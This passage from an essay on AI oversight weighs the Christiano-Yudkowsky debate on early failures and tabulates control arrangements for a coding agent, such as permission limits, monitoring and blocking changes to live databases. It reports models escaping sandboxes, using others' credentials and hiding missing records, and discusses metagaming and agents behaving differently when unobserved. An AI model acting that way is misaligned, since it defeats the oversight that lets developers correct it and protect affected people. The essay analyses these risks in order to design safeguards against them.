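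Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much a failure in a weak system resembles a failure in a strong one. Events since 2022 support Christiano's view that informative failures come early. In 2026 developers caught models escaping sandboxes, using other people's credentials and hiding missing records, all before any of this was catastrophic. The growth of metagaming supports Yudkowsky's argument, as do earlier models that behaved well only because they couldn't do otherwise. Both make a clean record at one level of ability weaker evidence about the next. The disagreement remains unsettled because no one has yet observed a system at the level Yudkowsky is worried about.

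His argument also applies on a smaller scale, without any assumption about human extinction. The first time a developer gives a system the chance to do something permanent, that attempt is critical for whoever would bear the harm. The coding agent's first repair of a live hospital database is critical for the patients, even if the agent has completed 3 million harmless sessions. The developer can postpone such moments by withholding permission, but only while the permission system can restrain the agent.

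### Where feedback is enough

Feedback is enough when people can undo the first error, monitoring will detect it, and a correction takes effect before the system or its users change again. The system must also behave much the same whether or not it expects somebody to notice, and the developer must not have trained it to satisfy the monitor. If any of these conditions fails, the developer needs a limit in place before the behaviour occurs. The coding agent therefore needs different arrangements for different parts of the product.

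| What the developer has to manage | Difficulty | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of permission requests | Bad wording wastes minutes, and complaints arrive within days | Adjust freely from live use |
| The malware classifier's threshold | Attackers react to each change | Adjust from live use within a range fixed at launch, and stop if successive corrections grow |
| Users' ratings | Users can't see whether the agent really ran its tests | Use ratings for tone, and have separate software check whether the work was done |
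| Saved notes and scripts | The agent can change faster than staff can respond | List the permitted changes beforehand |
| Sessions that nobody may read | Monitoring covers little, and the agent may infer this | Give the agent fewer permissions there from the start |
| Changes to live databases | The first error may be permanent | Block them until the developer has tested the backups |

Fixed limits also need revision. The developer should base revisions on deliberate attacks by its strongest model, not on months without an incident. If the attacks succeed and the developer can't repair the limit, it should not give that model the access the limit was meant to make safe.
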